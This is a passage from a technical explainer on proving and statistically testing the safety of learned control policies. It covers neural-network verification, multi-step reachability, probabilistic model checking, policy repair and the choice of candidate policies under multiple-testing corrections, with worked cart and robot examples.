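The difficulty is the number of cases. A network with 30 such neurons has up to 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion, and each further neuron doubles that. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case.

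### Why a safe policy can fail

A faster method computes a range that is certain to contain every possible output. If the whole range is safe, the property holds. If the whole range is forbidden, the policy violates it. If the range includes both safe and forbidden outputs, the verdict is "unknown".

The computed range is often larger than the true one. Suppose a tiny network has one input x between 0 and 2 and two neurons, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 1). The lead of the best turning score over the forward score is h₁ − h₂ + 0.25. The true lead is always between 0.25 and 1.25, so the robot never drives forward. Computing the range of each neuron separately gives a different answer:

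| Input range | h₁ | h₂ | Computed lead | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −0.75 to 2.25 | Unknown |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.25 to 1.25 | Safe |
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.25 to 2.25 | Safe |

The −0.75 in the first row combines the smallest h₁, which occurs at x = 0, with the largest h₂, which occurs at x = 2. No single input produces both. This is called over-approximation, and here it would cause a false rejection. Splitting the input range in half avoids this, because each half can be proved safe.

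Over-approximation cannot cause a false acceptance under the model, because the computed range always contains the true one. More computation reduces false rejections, as more data does in a statistical test.

Splitting takes far more computation as the number of inputs grows. Cutting each input into ten parts gives 10,000 pieces for a policy with four inputs and a trillion for one with twelve. Branch-and-bound methods reduce the work by splitting only the pieces that are still unknown. They can also split on a neuron's two cases instead of on an input.

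Tighter bounds reduce the need to split the input range. Many tools track how each neuron depends on the input by bounding its value above and below with straight lines. In the example, h₁ equals x and h₂ is never more than x ÷ 2, so the lead is at least x ÷ 2 + 0.25, which proves safety over the whole range without splitting it. In the tool comparison by Marzari and colleagues, such methods consistently outperformed exact solvers as the number of properties to check grew.

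### Following the policy over many steps

A robot that always turns when an obstacle is directly ahead can still hit it by turning too late. To rule this out, the verifier has to include the robot's motion and follow it over time. It starts with a set of possible states S₀ and repeatedly computes

Sₜ₊₁ = all states that the policy and the model can produce from Sₜ in one step

The policy is safe up to step n if none of the sets S₀ to Sₙ contains an unsafe state.

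Suppose a cart is between 3.0 and 3.4 metres from a person standing still. Its policy is to move half a metre closer if the distance is more than 2.2 metres and to stop otherwise.

| Step | Possible distances to the person |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 to 3.4 m |
| 1 | 2.5 to 2.9 m |
| 2 | 2.0 to 2.4 m |
| 3 | 1.7 to 1.9 m, or 2.0 to 2.2 m |

At step 2 the policy's threshold splits the set in two, because the cart stops in one part and moves in the other. After step 3 the cart stays where it is, so for all of the starting distances it never comes closer than 1.7 metres.

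Computing these sets exactly is generally intractable for a system with a neural network and realistic motion. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that tools instead compute a slightly larger set at each step and use it as the start of the next. The excess can then build up. If each step overestimated the set's width by 1%, the set would be about 10% too wide after 10 steps and more than seven times its true width after 200.

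In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) try to limit this growth by bounding the network and the system's motion together. Their method tracks how states at different steps depend on each other, and can split the states or the network's neurons when a bound is too loose.

A step-by-step proof also covers only the steps it checks. To cover all future time, the operators could look for a set of safe states that the cart can never leave once inside. A control barrier function describes such a set. When a neural network approximates the function, the approximation needs its own proof. Wan and colleagues point out that one paper on such functions omitted this proof from its experiments.

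### Calculating a violation probability

Probabilistic model checking suits requirements that allow some violations. It needs a model with finitely many states and the probability of each move between them. Once the policy fixes an action for every state, software can calculate the probability of a violation and compare it with the safety limit.

Suppose a cart reaches a crossing. If nobody is there, it gets across 80% of the time, and a person appears the other 20%. The policy waits whenever a person is there. At the next step, the person has left in 50% of cases, is still there in 40%, and has come too close to the cart in 10%. Let x be the probability of an eventual close pass from an empty crossing, and y the same probability when a person is there. Then

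x = 0.2y

y = 0.5x + 0.4y + 0.1

The solution is y = 20% and x = 4%, so the policy meets the 5% limit. Suppose a second policy drives on when a person is there, which leads to a close pass 30% of the time and a completed crossing otherwise. Then y is 30% and x is 6%, so this policy fails. These figures need no confidence bounds because the calculation covers every possible run of the model.

The size of the network matters much less than in the earlier methods, because the software only has to run the policy once in each state the policy can reach. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) checks a network with four layers of 512 neurons that chooses drug and fluid doses for patients with sepsis. The patient model has 717 states and is based on about 17,000 patient records. In this model, the probability of death under the policy is 12.49%, the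 lowest any policy can achieve, while the worst possible policy would reach 36.7%.

The model represents real patients crudely, since it groups them into 716 clusters and uses records from 2001 to 2012. Gross also found that the policy depended mostly on the previous fluid dose and much less on the patient's current condition. This did no harm in the model but might outside it.

A high share of correct decisions can't replace calculating the probability that a policy meets its requirement. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), a simulated taxi has to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on less than four units of fuel. One network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of states, but its probability of meeting this requirement was zero. Without the fuel requirement, two networks that chose an optimal action in only 39%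 of states were still certain to complete both jobs, because their mistakes were in states that didn't affect the result.

When the model's probabilities are uncertain, the check can again reject a good policy. Suppose the operators know only that the 10% figure for a person coming too close to the waiting cart is between 5% and 15%, with the 40% changing to compensate. The violation probability x is then between 2.2% and 5.5%. A cautious check uses the upper figure and rejects the policy, although the true violation rate may well be 4%. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) report in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* that Storm, the model checker Gross uses, supports models with such ranges. If the ranges are confidence intervals from data, the final result also has an error probability, as with any statistical test.

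### Near-perfect scores without a proof

A policy can score almost perfectly and still have no proof of safety beyond a few seconds of operation. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) tested this on CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. A run fails if the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees or the cart leaves its track. The policy earns one point per step until it fails, up to 500, so the score measures how long it stays safe.

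The policies were decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the pole's angle is above a threshold. This makes them easier to verify than neural networks. The verifier represents the possible states as boxes, cuts each box along the tree's thresholds, and computes where each piece goes next under the one action the tree chooses for it.

König and colleagues selected six trees that averaged at least 490 points over 30 runs. All six passed a 10-step check, the length that earlier work had used. But the verifier could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and for one tree the proof ended after 27 steps.

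These results do not show that all six trees are unsafe, because the verifier ran out of memory on some of them before reaching a result. A separate search with random starting states found real failures within 200 steps for two trees. One of these failed from only 12 of 100 million starting states, so a test of 1,000 runs would have about a one in 8,000 chance of finding a failure. With δ at 5%, a zero-failure test would need about 25 million runs to rule out a failure rate that low.

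Under a 5% limit, failing that tree would be a false rejection. If no failure is tolerable, the rejection is correct, and ordinary testing would almost certainly have missed the failure that justifies it.

Over-approximation also affected the CartPole results. For 18 policies, König and colleagues took the part of the starting region that led to the first apparent violation, split it into 16 smaller boxes, and verified each one. In 16 of 21 cases, the proof for every smaller box continued past the step where the original proof had ended. In those cases, the apparent violation at that step was an artefact of over-approximation, although the policy might still fail later.

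The effect was much smaller on MountainCarContinuous, a version of the Mountain Car task in which the car has to reach the hilltop within 200 steps. Across six policies, the verifier could not prove success for 2,737 of 6,144 starting regions. Simulations found a failure in 2,698 of those, so at most 39 were false rejections, or about 1% of the regions that were truly safe.

### Repairing a policy that fails

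VESPA also uses failed proofs to improve the policy. On CartPole, the procedure repeats four steps:

1. **Verify.** The verifier moves the possible states forward until a box contains an unsafe state.
2. **Trace back.** It reverses the last ten actions to find the states that led to the violation.
3. **Retrain.** Half of the new training runs start from those states, and the rest start normally.
4. **Verify again.** The new policy replaces the old one if its proof covers at least as many steps.

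Unlike a statistical test, this procedure needs no correction for repeated attempts, because a policy that is unsafe in the model can never pass.

König and colleagues compared VESPA with an otherwise identical procedure in which all training runs start normally.

| | Before repair | VESPA | Same procedure, normal starts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: average steps proven safe | 63.8 | At least 92.7 | At least 85.2 |
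| CartPole: average score | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| MountainCarContinuous: runs ending with a full proof | None | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| MountainCarContinuous: average score | 84 | 92 | 92 |

The starting states from failed proofs made repair faster on CartPole, where VESPA needed two rounds to reach a level that took the other procedure ten. But most of the total gain came from further training combined with repeated verification, which both procedures included. On MountainCarContinuous, the 60 runs started from only six distinct policies, so the gap between 53 and 46 is uncertain.

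Repair lowered the average CartPole score by 15%. König and colleagues suggest the score fell because the new training runs stopped at step 200, while the score covers up to 500 steps.

No CartPole policy was proved safe for all 200 steps. In 40 of the 48 VESPA runs, the verifier ran out of memory. König and colleagues had also excluded 13 groups of policies for which the first verification did not return an "unsafe" verdict within the memory limit, so the results cover only policies that the verifier could handle at the start. The method also needs an exact description of the system's motion, and its proofs hold only up to the chosen number of steps.

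### How large a system the tools can handle

Current tools work best on single decisions by fairly simple networks. The comparison by Marzari and colleagues covers fully connected networks for aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) and for the CartPole, LunarLander and Dubin's rejoin tasks. Each check concerns one decision under sensor noise.

Exact methods can be slow even on tasks like these. On another benchmark in the survey, VCAS, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find every input that triggers a forbidden action. An approximate method found 90.8% of them in 12.8 seconds, and a probabilistic one found 90.5% in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06%. The faster methods are useful for finding where a policy goes wrong, but the inputs they miss could include dangerous ones.

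Proofs over many steps are further behind. Marzari and colleagues say that the field has no standard benchmarks for them and that scalability is the main bottleneck. Akinwande and colleagues agree that the best solvers cannot yet handle the networks and motion of real autonomous systems. Some shared test problems exist for neural controllers in general, and four tools attempted 12 of them in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026). *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams and 25 benchmarks in the equivalent competition for networks on their own.

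The published examples give an idea of the scale:

| Type of proof | Policy | System | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many steps (VESPA) | Decision tree with at most 128 end points | CartPole, four state variables | Memory usually ran out before 200 steps |
| Violation probability (Gross) | Network with four layers of 512 neurons | Sepsis model, 717 states | Probability calculated |
| Violation probability (Gross) | Network with two layers of 32 neurons | Taxi model, up to 16,496 states | Probability calculated |

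Verifiers mostly cannot handle language models. Many verifiers rely on splitting each neuron's calculation into two cases, and the calculations in a transformer network do not split neatly that way. A language model's output also depends on a text history of varying length. The only tool for transformers in the survey's list covers robustness in a single step, and Marzari and colleagues rate it as not ready for use on learned policies.

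Probabilistic model checking avoids the first difficulty because it only needs the policy's chosen action in each state. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to language models. But the method works only if each decision depends on the current state alone and the environment is small enough for the software to explore every state the policy can reach.

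## Choosing a candidate without spoiling the test

Training usually produces many policies, from different random seeds, settings and stages of training. A statistical test, unlike a proof, can pass an unsafe policy by luck, and each additional policy tested is another chance for that to happen. The operators therefore have to choose among the policies without using up their error allowance.

Suppose a team has twenty candidates, all slightly over the limit, and tests each one on its own runs with δ at 5%. The chance that all twenty fail is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. For k unsafe candidates, the chance that at least one passes is at most 1 − (1 − δ)^k if the tests are independent, and at most kδ in any case. The second bound, called the union bound, matters when the candidates share test data, as they do with a log. Thomas and colleagues point out in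 their 2015 paper on policy improvement that even a search over two policies can have an error rate of 2δ if both are tested on all the data.

Picking the best result without any formal test has the same effect. If twenty cart controllers each have a true violation rate of 6% and the operators test each in 200 runs, the lowest measured rate will average about 3.1%, well below the 5% limit. In *CSPI-MT*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) simulated a case where no candidate was better than the baseline. Adopting the candidate with the largest estimated gain was a mistake more than 80% of the time.

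### Splitting the data

The four-step check already provides the main remedy by setting aside test data for one final test. The operators can compare as many policies as they like on the remaining data, called the selection data. If a controller reached 3.1% there by luck, that luck doesn't carry over to the test, because the test runs are independent of the selection runs. Only one policy reaches the test, so δ needs no correction for the number compared.

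When the operators can run the policy directly, they can collect new runs for the test. With a fixed log, each run they use for selection leaves one fewer for the test. Thomas and colleagues use 20% of the log for selection. *Safety Test*, part of UMass's Seldonian tutorial, uses 40% but calls that choice arbitrary and says the best split is an open question.

With 1,000 logged runs, raising the share used for selection from 20% to 40% increases the selection data from 200 runs to 400. This reduces the noise in the comparison by 29%, which makes a poor choice of candidate less likely. But it also cuts the test data from 800 runs to 600, which widens the margin of a t-test by 15% and makes the test more likely to reject a good candidate.

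In *SNPL*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025) compared three ways to split simulated data between selecting one of 2,500 candidate policies and testing it. The procedure returned a new policy in 51% of trials when 25% of the data went to selection, 40% with an even split, and 21% when 75% went to selection. A small selection set was enough because the differences between policies in this simulation were large relative to the noise.

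A small test set can also make an approximate test unreliable. In another experiment, which used at most 500 records and put 75% of them into selection, up to 44% of the policies that passed were unsafe. That split left at most 125 records for a test that relies on large samples.

### Choosing a policy that is likely to pass

A candidate chosen only for reward will often fail the test, so Thomas and colleagues predict the test's result during selection. For each policy, they calculate the confidence bound from the selection data, but use the size of the test set in the formula. Among the policies they predict will pass, they choose the one with the highest estimated reward. If they predict that none will pass, they choose the one with the best predicted bound.

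UMass' *Candidate Selection* applies the same idea to upper bounds on harm. Its formula is

predicted upper bound = selection mean + 2 × (selection standard deviation ÷ √m) × t

Here m is the number of data points in the test set. The 2 compensates for overfitting, since a search over many policies favours those that happened to do well on the selection data. The 2 does not appear in the real test.

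Suppose the baseline makes 12 deliveries an hour and the operators are choosing among three faster controllers. The test will use 600 runs, with τ at 5% and δ at 10%.

| Controller | Deliveries per hour | Violation rate in selection data | Predicted bound | Predicted bound with doubled margin | Chance of passing if the measured rate is exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 4.5% | 5.6% | 6.7% | 25% |
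| B | 18 | 3.5% | 4.5% | 5.4% | 72% |
| C | 16 | 2.5% | 3.3% | 4.1% | 98% |

All three measured rates are below the limit, so operators who ignored the test would choose A, which would probably fail. Operators who used the ordinary predicted bound would choose B, and those who doubled the margin would choose C.

Cho and colleagues use a less abrupt rule in their 2024 paper, multiplying the estimated chance of passing by the estimated gain over the baseline. This gives 2.0 for A, 4.3 for B and 3.9 for C, so B wins narrowly. But if these three are the best of a large search, their measured rates are probably too low and C is the better choice. Training a language model to a stricter limit than the test will apply has a similar purpose.

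When there is little selection data, a search can still find a policy that seems excellent and then fails. Thomas and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the candidate near the baseline. The candidate follows a new policy with probability α and the baseline otherwise:

π_candidate = α × π_new + (1 − α) × π_baseline

If the baseline takes an action with probability 0.4 and α is 0.5, the candidate's probability for that action must be between 0.2 and 0.7. The procedure chooses α by cross-validation. It divides the selection data into as many as 20 parts, optimises a policy on all but one part, scores it on the remaining part, and averages the scores over all parts.

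With this restriction, the most cautious 2015 bound needed 400 runs of the Mountain Car task to guarantee an improvement, down from 900. Thomas and colleagues state the 400 figure but do not show the results behind it.

Staying near the baseline also keeps importance weights small. In the example, an unrestricted candidate could have a weight of 2.5 at that step, while the mixed one could have at most 1.75. Over 20 such steps, the largest possible weight is 91 million for the unrestricted candidate and 73,000 for the mixed one. The drawback is that a candidate close to the baseline cannot be much better than it. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) is more selective, letting the learned policy abstain in some cases and leaving those to the baseline.

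### Estimates that favour the worse policy

An estimator can be unbiased and still rank the worse of two policies first most of the time. In *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill (2017) show this with a chain of ten positions. Moving left earns 1 point and returns the agent to the start. Moving right earns nothing until the last position, where each further move right earns 10 points.

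One candidate policy moves left 99% of the time, and the other moves right 99% of the time and earns several times as much. The log comes from a policy that chooses each direction half the time, so both candidates are equally close to it. With 1,000 logged runs of 200 steps each, importance sampling ranked the worse policy higher about 60% of the time, and weighted importance sampling did so about 95% of the time.

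This happens because the better policy earns its points in runs that the log rarely contains, so its estimate from any one log is usually far too low.

Importance sampling can also favour policies that produce short runs, because a long run's weight is the product of more ratios and is usually tiny. In a second example, half of the runs last 2 steps and half last 80. The policy that does well in the long runs is worth about 40 points and the other about 1.4, but the median weighted estimates were 0.02 for the better policy and 1.98 for the worse one. Doroudi and colleagues warn that this could matter for educational games and chatbots, where a bad policy may make users leave early.

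These errors do not raise the chance of false acceptance, because the final test uses separate data and a valid bound. But they can lead operators to test a poor candidate when a better one is available. The 2015 procedure is vulnerable to this problem because it estimates reward with weighted importance sampling during selection.

Doroudi and colleagues derive a condition that guarantees that ordinary importance sampling picks the better policy at least half the time:

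w₁ × V₁ + w₂ × V₂ ≤ (difference in true value) × √( 2n ÷ ln 2 )

Here w is a policy's largest possible weight and V is its largest possible score. The condition requires about 6 billion logged runs for two cart policies whose safety scores differ by five percentage points and whose largest weight is 3,325, as in the example with 20 crossings. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so smaller logs may work, though without a guarantee.

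As a practical remedy for the bias towards short runs, they also propose making a separate weighted estimate for each run length and then combining the estimates. This solved the example with runs of 2 and 80 steps. In another example, where the policy affected how long runs lasted, the method still usually selected the worse of two policies when they were close in value.

In the ten-position chain, estimates from a learned model of the environment would rank the better policy higher. Such estimates can also rank the wrong policy higher, but choosing a candidate does not require a guarantee. The operators can therefore compare policies with a model, importance sampling or both, and use the strict bound only in the test.

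### Testing several candidates openly

If the single candidate fails, the operators learn nothing about the others. They can instead test k candidates, provided they correct for the number of tests, for example by giving each test an error allowance of δ/k (the Bonferroni correction). By the union bound, the chance that at least one unsafe candidate passes is then at most δ, so the operators may deploy any candidate that passes.

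With a limit of 1% and δ at 5%, correcting for twenty candidates reduces each test's error allowance to 0.25% and increases the clean runs required by the zero-failure test from 299 to 597. Even 1,000 candidates would require only 986 clean runs per test, because the number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. All the candidates can share the same logged data, but direct trials require separate runs for each one, so testing all twenty could take 11,940 runs.

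The correction makes each good policy less likely to pass. A policy with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes the 299-run test 74% of the time and the 597-run test 55% of the time. But if three of the twenty candidates are this good, the chance that at least one passes the 597-run test is 91%. Testing several candidates is therefore most useful when more than one is probably safe and the selection data cannot show which.

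Zorzi and colleagues use this correction for robots that work with unfamiliar teammates. In one of their simulated tasks, when they chose the policy with the best estimated reward and skipped the test, they got an unreliable policy 10–25% of the time, depending on the amount of data. With the corrected test, this never happened.

*Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), which concerns decisions about medical treatment, also corrects for the number of tests that each policy undergoes. Each policy gets one test of coverage, plus one test of harm for each of G groups of severe cases, one of which contains all the severe cases. To be certified overall, a policy must pass the coverage test and the harm test for all severe cases together, but it need not pass the other harm tests. With M policies, each test gets an allowance of δ ÷ (M × (1 + G)). If δ is 5%, twenty policies and four groups make 100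 tests, each with an allowance of 0.05%.

Dividing by M alone would be enough to limit false acceptance, since having to pass a second test does not make an unsafe policy more likely to be certified. The extra division makes all the reported bounds valid at the same time, including those for the other groups. The list of policies must be final before anyone sees the test results, and adding a policy after a failure would require a new argument for the guarantee.

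### Testing in a fixed order

When the candidates have a natural order, the operators can avoid dividing δ. Suppose they have one controller with twenty possible speed caps, from 0.5 to 2.4 metres per second. They test the slowest first, with the full δ. If it passes, they test the next, and they stop at the first failure. They may then deploy any cap that passed, normally the fastest.

The proof in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) depends on the first unsafe candidate in the testing order. If that candidate fails, testing stops before reaching any other unsafe candidate. The procedure can therefore make an error only if that first unsafe candidate passes, which has probability at most δ no matter how many unsafe candidates come later.

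*Learn then Test* (2021) turns this into a general method for choosing a setting with controlled risk:

1. **List the settings.** For each one, the hypothesis to reject is that its risk exceeds the limit.
2. **Calculate a p-value for each.** This is an upper limit on the probability of a result at least this good if the hypothesis were true. For 299 clean runs and a limit of 1%, it is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%.
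3. **Apply a correction for multiple tests.** Bonferroni and fixed-order testing both work.
4. **Choose freely among the settings that pass.** The guarantee covers all of them together.

Any order keeps the error rate within δ, as long as nobody uses the test data to choose it, but a bad order can leave safe candidates untested. If the first candidate fails, the procedure returns nothing, even if the other nineteen are safe. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) starts with short lists of recommendations that are almost certain to meet the limit and lengthens them until the test fails.

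Even a good order carries some risk of rejecting good caps. If the first five speed caps all have a true violation rate of 0.1% and each gets its own 299-run test, the chance of passing all five is 22%. Under Bonferroni, the fifth cap would pass 55% of the time, though its test would take twice as many runs. Larger tests that allow a few violations would reduce this risk.

*Learn then Test* also allows several starting points in the order, each with an equal share of δ. With four starting points and δ at 5%, each sequence uses 1.25%, and an early failure in one sequence doesn't stop the others. In the paper's experiments, fixed-order testing had much more power than Bonferroni, whether it used one starting point or several.

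### Using the similarity between candidates

The Bonferroni correction allows for the worst case, in which each unsafe candidate would pass by chance on a different data set. Similar candidates tested on the same data tend to pass by chance together, so they need a smaller correction. Cho and colleagues use this smaller correction in CSPI-MT, their 2024 method for policies that treat everyone whose score is at or above a cutoff.

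The method uses 20% of the data for selection and 80% for the test. It first picks the cutoff most likely to pass. It then considers cutoffs with higher estimated gains, starting with those whose estimates correlate most strongly with the first cutoff's estimate. It adds a cutoff only if the whole group should still pass.

The test simulates 10,000 sets of correlated errors to find how wide the margins must be for all the bounds to hold at once. With δ at 5%, a normal approximation gives a margin of 1.64 standard errors for one candidate and 2.81 for twenty with a Bonferroni correction. The simulated joint margin lies between the two and is close to 1.64 when the cutoffs are nearly identical.

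Cho and colleagues compared CSPI-MT with the t-test version of the 2015 procedure. With δ at 5%, CSPI-MT found a passing policy more than twice as often on two simulated data sets, and about 50% more often on resampled data from a French trial of job counselling, in which the cutoff was a person's age.

A version that tests a single cutoff achieved similar gains, so much of the improvement comes from the doubly robust estimates that both versions use. Testing several cutoffs helped most in a simulation where large groups of people did not respond to the treatment, which made the best cutoff hard to identify. The guarantee is only approximate for finite samples, although error rates stayed within δ in the simulation where the baseline was already the best policy.

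### Selecting and testing on the same data

SNPL, the 2025 method by Cho and colleagues, uses every record for both selection and testing. This would normally invalidate the test, because the chosen policy's result would be partly due to luck in those records. SNPL limits the problem by adding random noise to the selection, so that no single record can influence it much.

The formal condition, which comes from research on data privacy, is that changing one record may multiply the probability of any particular selection by at most e^ε. In the main experiments, ε was 0.1 ÷ √n, where n is the number of records. With 12,000 records, changing one can therefore raise the probability of a selection by at most about 0.09%.

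The method works as follows:

1. **Reduce the error allowance.** This pays for the remaining influence of the data on the selection. With the settings in the experiments, an allowance of 10% falls to about 8.1%.
2. **Select a few policies with noise.** For each policy, SNPL calculates confidence bounds for all the requirements, takes the worst one and adds noise. It keeps the policy if the result is above a threshold that is also noisy, and stops after about ten.
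3. **Test the selected policies without noise.** The bounds use the same data and correct only for the policies selected.
4. **Return the best policy that passes.** If none does, the baseline stays.

Cho and colleagues tried SNPL on a technology company's data about text messages. They wanted to keep more users without raising message costs by more than 50%. With 2,949 candidate policies and two requirements, a Bonferroni correction would leave each test an error allowance of about 0.0017%. SNPL can allow each test about 0.4% when ten policies are selected.

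With 12,000 records and bounds valid for any sample size, SNPL returned a new policy in 99.3% of trials. Bonferroni and the three data splits did so in at most 34%. None of SNPL's policies broke the requirements.

In the simulation with 2,500 candidates and clearer differences, SNPL did much worse than the alternatives. It returned a new policy in 20% of trials, compared with 54% for Bonferroni and 51% for the split with 25% of the data used for selection. Cho and colleagues designed SNPL for large sets of policies whose effects are small relative to the noise, and it seems best reserved for those cases.

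SNPL also doesn't remove the need for separate training data. Most of the company's roughly 1.2 million records went into building the 2,949 policies, and the 13,000 records for selection and testing had to be separate from those. SNPL avoids only the split between choosing a policy from a finished list and testing it. The method covers only one-step decisions, so the results don't show how well it would handle the large weights that arise in long runs.

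### Retraining after a failed test

After a policy fails the test, the team will usually want to retrain it and test it again. Whether the team can reuse the test data depends on what they learned from the failure.

Suppose a controller fails in 4 of 299 fixed simulator scenarios. The team adds those four to the training data, and the new controller passes all 299. This shows that it handles those scenarios but is little evidence about how it handles others. Lowering δ by any ordinary amount would not make the test valid, because the team could have produced an enormous number of different controllers depending on the details of the failures.

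If the team learns only that a candidate failed, it can reuse the test data for up to k attempts with a Bonferroni correction, which gives each test an allowance of δ/k. The process ends at the first pass, so the team reaches a third candidate only after two failures. The test data can therefore affect whether the team needs a third candidate, but not which policy it is.

With fresh test data for every attempt, the team can study each failure in detail, but it still has to divide δ among the attempts. One schedule gives half of δ to the first attempt, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third, and so on, so the total never exceeds δ, however many attempts there are. For a limit of 1% and δ at 5%, the first three zero-failure tests need 368, 437 and 505 clean runs. Curcio and colleagues' procedure for drones and balancing carts restarts verification without correcting for repeated attempts.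 They could add such a schedule to it.

Thomas and colleagues faced the same problem when they extended their 2015 procedure to improve a policy repeatedly. In each round, their algorithm Daedalus collects new runs from the accepted policy with the highest estimated reward, adds a fifth of them to the selection data and the rest to the test data, and tests one new candidate. When it accepts a policy, it discards the test data.

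The chance that Daedalus accepts an unsafe policy is at most δ in each round. Over k rounds, the union bound limits the chance of accepting at least one unsafe policy to kδ. The proceedings version of the paper prints this limit as 2δ, which is correct for two rounds but not in general, and is probably a misprint. With δ at 5%, the limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds. Keeping the limit at 5% over 20 rounds would require a δ of 0.25% in each.

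A second algorithm, Daedalus2, keeps all its test data and reuses them in later rounds, so a candidate can depend on some of the data used to test it. Old test runs affect which policy the algorithm accepts, that policy collects the next selection data, and those data shape the next candidate. The per-round guarantee therefore holds only until the first change of policy.

Thomas and colleagues recommend Daedalus2 anyway, because they expect the bias to be small and the benefit of a growing test set to be large. This version produced the low error rates in their three tasks, so reusing the data did no visible harm there. Daedalus2 also made better use of its data than a single round of selection and testing. With 200 runs on Mountain Car, it reached between 0.70 and 0.86 of the maximum score with the two less cautious bounds, compared with about 0.6 for the single round.

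## How often good policies are rejected and what caution costs

Separating selection from testing keeps the test within its error allowance, but a policy within the limit can still fail. How often this happens depends on how far the policy's cost is below the limit, how much that cost varies, and the number of test runs. Operators can estimate the chance of such a failure before collecting test data.

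### The probability that a good policy passes

Let m be the margin, σ the standard deviation of the cost in one run, and n the number of test runs. Let z be the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ, which is 1.645 for a δ of 5%. In a large sample, the policy passes if

sample mean + z × σ ÷ √n ≤ τ

The true mean is τ − m, and the sample mean varies around it with a standard deviation of σ ÷ √n. The policy therefore passes if the sample mean is no more than m√n ÷ σ − z of these standard deviations above the true mean. The probability of that is

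power ≈ Φ( m√n ÷ σ − z )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With no margin, the formula gives Φ(−z), which is δ. Solving it for the number of runs gives

n ≈ ( (z + z_p) × σ ÷ m )²

Here z_p is the standard normal quantile for the desired power, 0.842 for 80%. Because m is squared, halving the margin quadruples the number of runs required.

When a run's cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, σ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the true violation rate. Suppose the safety limit is 5%, δ is 5%, and a cart controller has a true violation rate of 3%. Its margin is 0.02 and σ is 0.171. With 200 test runs, m√n ÷ σ is 1.658, barely more than z, so the controller passes only 51% of the time. It needs about 450 runs for 80% power. A controller with a true rate of 4% has half the margin and a slightly larger σ, so it needs about 2,400 runs for the same power.

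The formula also shows why tests on logged data reject so many good policies. In the earlier example with 20 crossings, the weighted safety scores have a standard deviation of about 24. For a candidate with the same margin of two percentage points, the test would need roughly 9 million logged runs to reach 80% power.

### How far off the formula is

The formula is too optimistic for a test that uses the exact binomial bound. The table compares the runs needed for 80% power.

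| True violation rate | Formula | Exact test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39 | 124 |
| 2% | 135 | 234 |
| 3% | 450 | About 600 |
| 4% | 2,400 | About 2,700 |

The error is largest for the safest policies, because their violations are too rare for the normal approximation to be accurate. For a true rate of 1%, the formula gives 39 runs, but the zero-failure test requires 59, so a policy could not pass in 39 runs even with no violations.

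The formula describes the t-test better, but the t-test's bound tends to be too low when violations are rare. With 200 runs, the t-test allows six violations and the exact test allows four.

| True rate and number of runs | Power from the formula | Power of the t-test | Power of the exact test | Chance that a controller at the 5% limit passes the t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, 200 runs | 51% | 61% | 28% | 12% |
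| 3%, 450 runs | 80% | 80% | 62% | 9% |
| 4%, 2,400 runs | 80% | 78% | 75% | 6% |

Part of the t-test's extra power therefore comes from exceeding the error allowance, which is 5% in every row. Operators who plan 450 runs with the formula and then apply the exact test have a 62% chance of passing the 3% controller instead of the 80% they expected. They should calculate power for the test they will use.

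### When one violation fails the policy

The zero-failure test can pass a policy with the fewest runs, but it rejects many good policies. With a failure-rate limit of 1% and δ at 5%, the 299-run test rejects 26% of policies that fail 0.1% of the time and 78% of those that fail 0.5% of the time.

To pass a zero-failure test 80% of the time, a policy needs a failure rate of about 1/13 of the limit if δ is 5%, or about 1/10 if δ is 10%. For small limits, these fractions hardly depend on the limit, because halving the limit roughly doubles the number of runs required.

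Allowing one violation raises the requirement from 299 runs to 473. A policy with a 0.1% violation rate then passes 92% of the time, but one with a 0.5% rate still passes only 32% of the time. To pass the 0.5% policy 80% of the time, the operators would need about 1,940 runs with up to 12 violations allowed. The zero-failure test is therefore sensible if the operators expect almost no violations, but a poor choice if a typical good policy has a violation rate of half the limit.

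### Two ways that caution lowers performance

A strict test sometimes rejects a good policy. It also leads teams that know about the test to choose or train milder policies than the limit allows, so that they have a better chance of passing. This second effect doesn't appear in the test results.

The three cart controllers from the discussion of candidate selection illustrate how often safety checks reject good policies and how much performance is lost to caution. Controller A makes 20 deliveries an hour with a violation rate of 4.5%, B makes 18 with 3.5%, and C makes 16 with 2.5%. The baseline makes 12. If these rates are exact, all three controllers are within the 5% limit, and operators who knew that would use A.

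Operators who must rely on a test should instead choose the controller with the highest expected deliveries, counting 12 deliveries an hour if it fails. The table uses the t-test with δ at 10%.

| Test runs | Best choice | Chance of passing | Expected deliveries per hour | Lost by choosing a milder controller | Lost through rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | C | 68% | 14.7 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
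| 600 | B | 72% | 16.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
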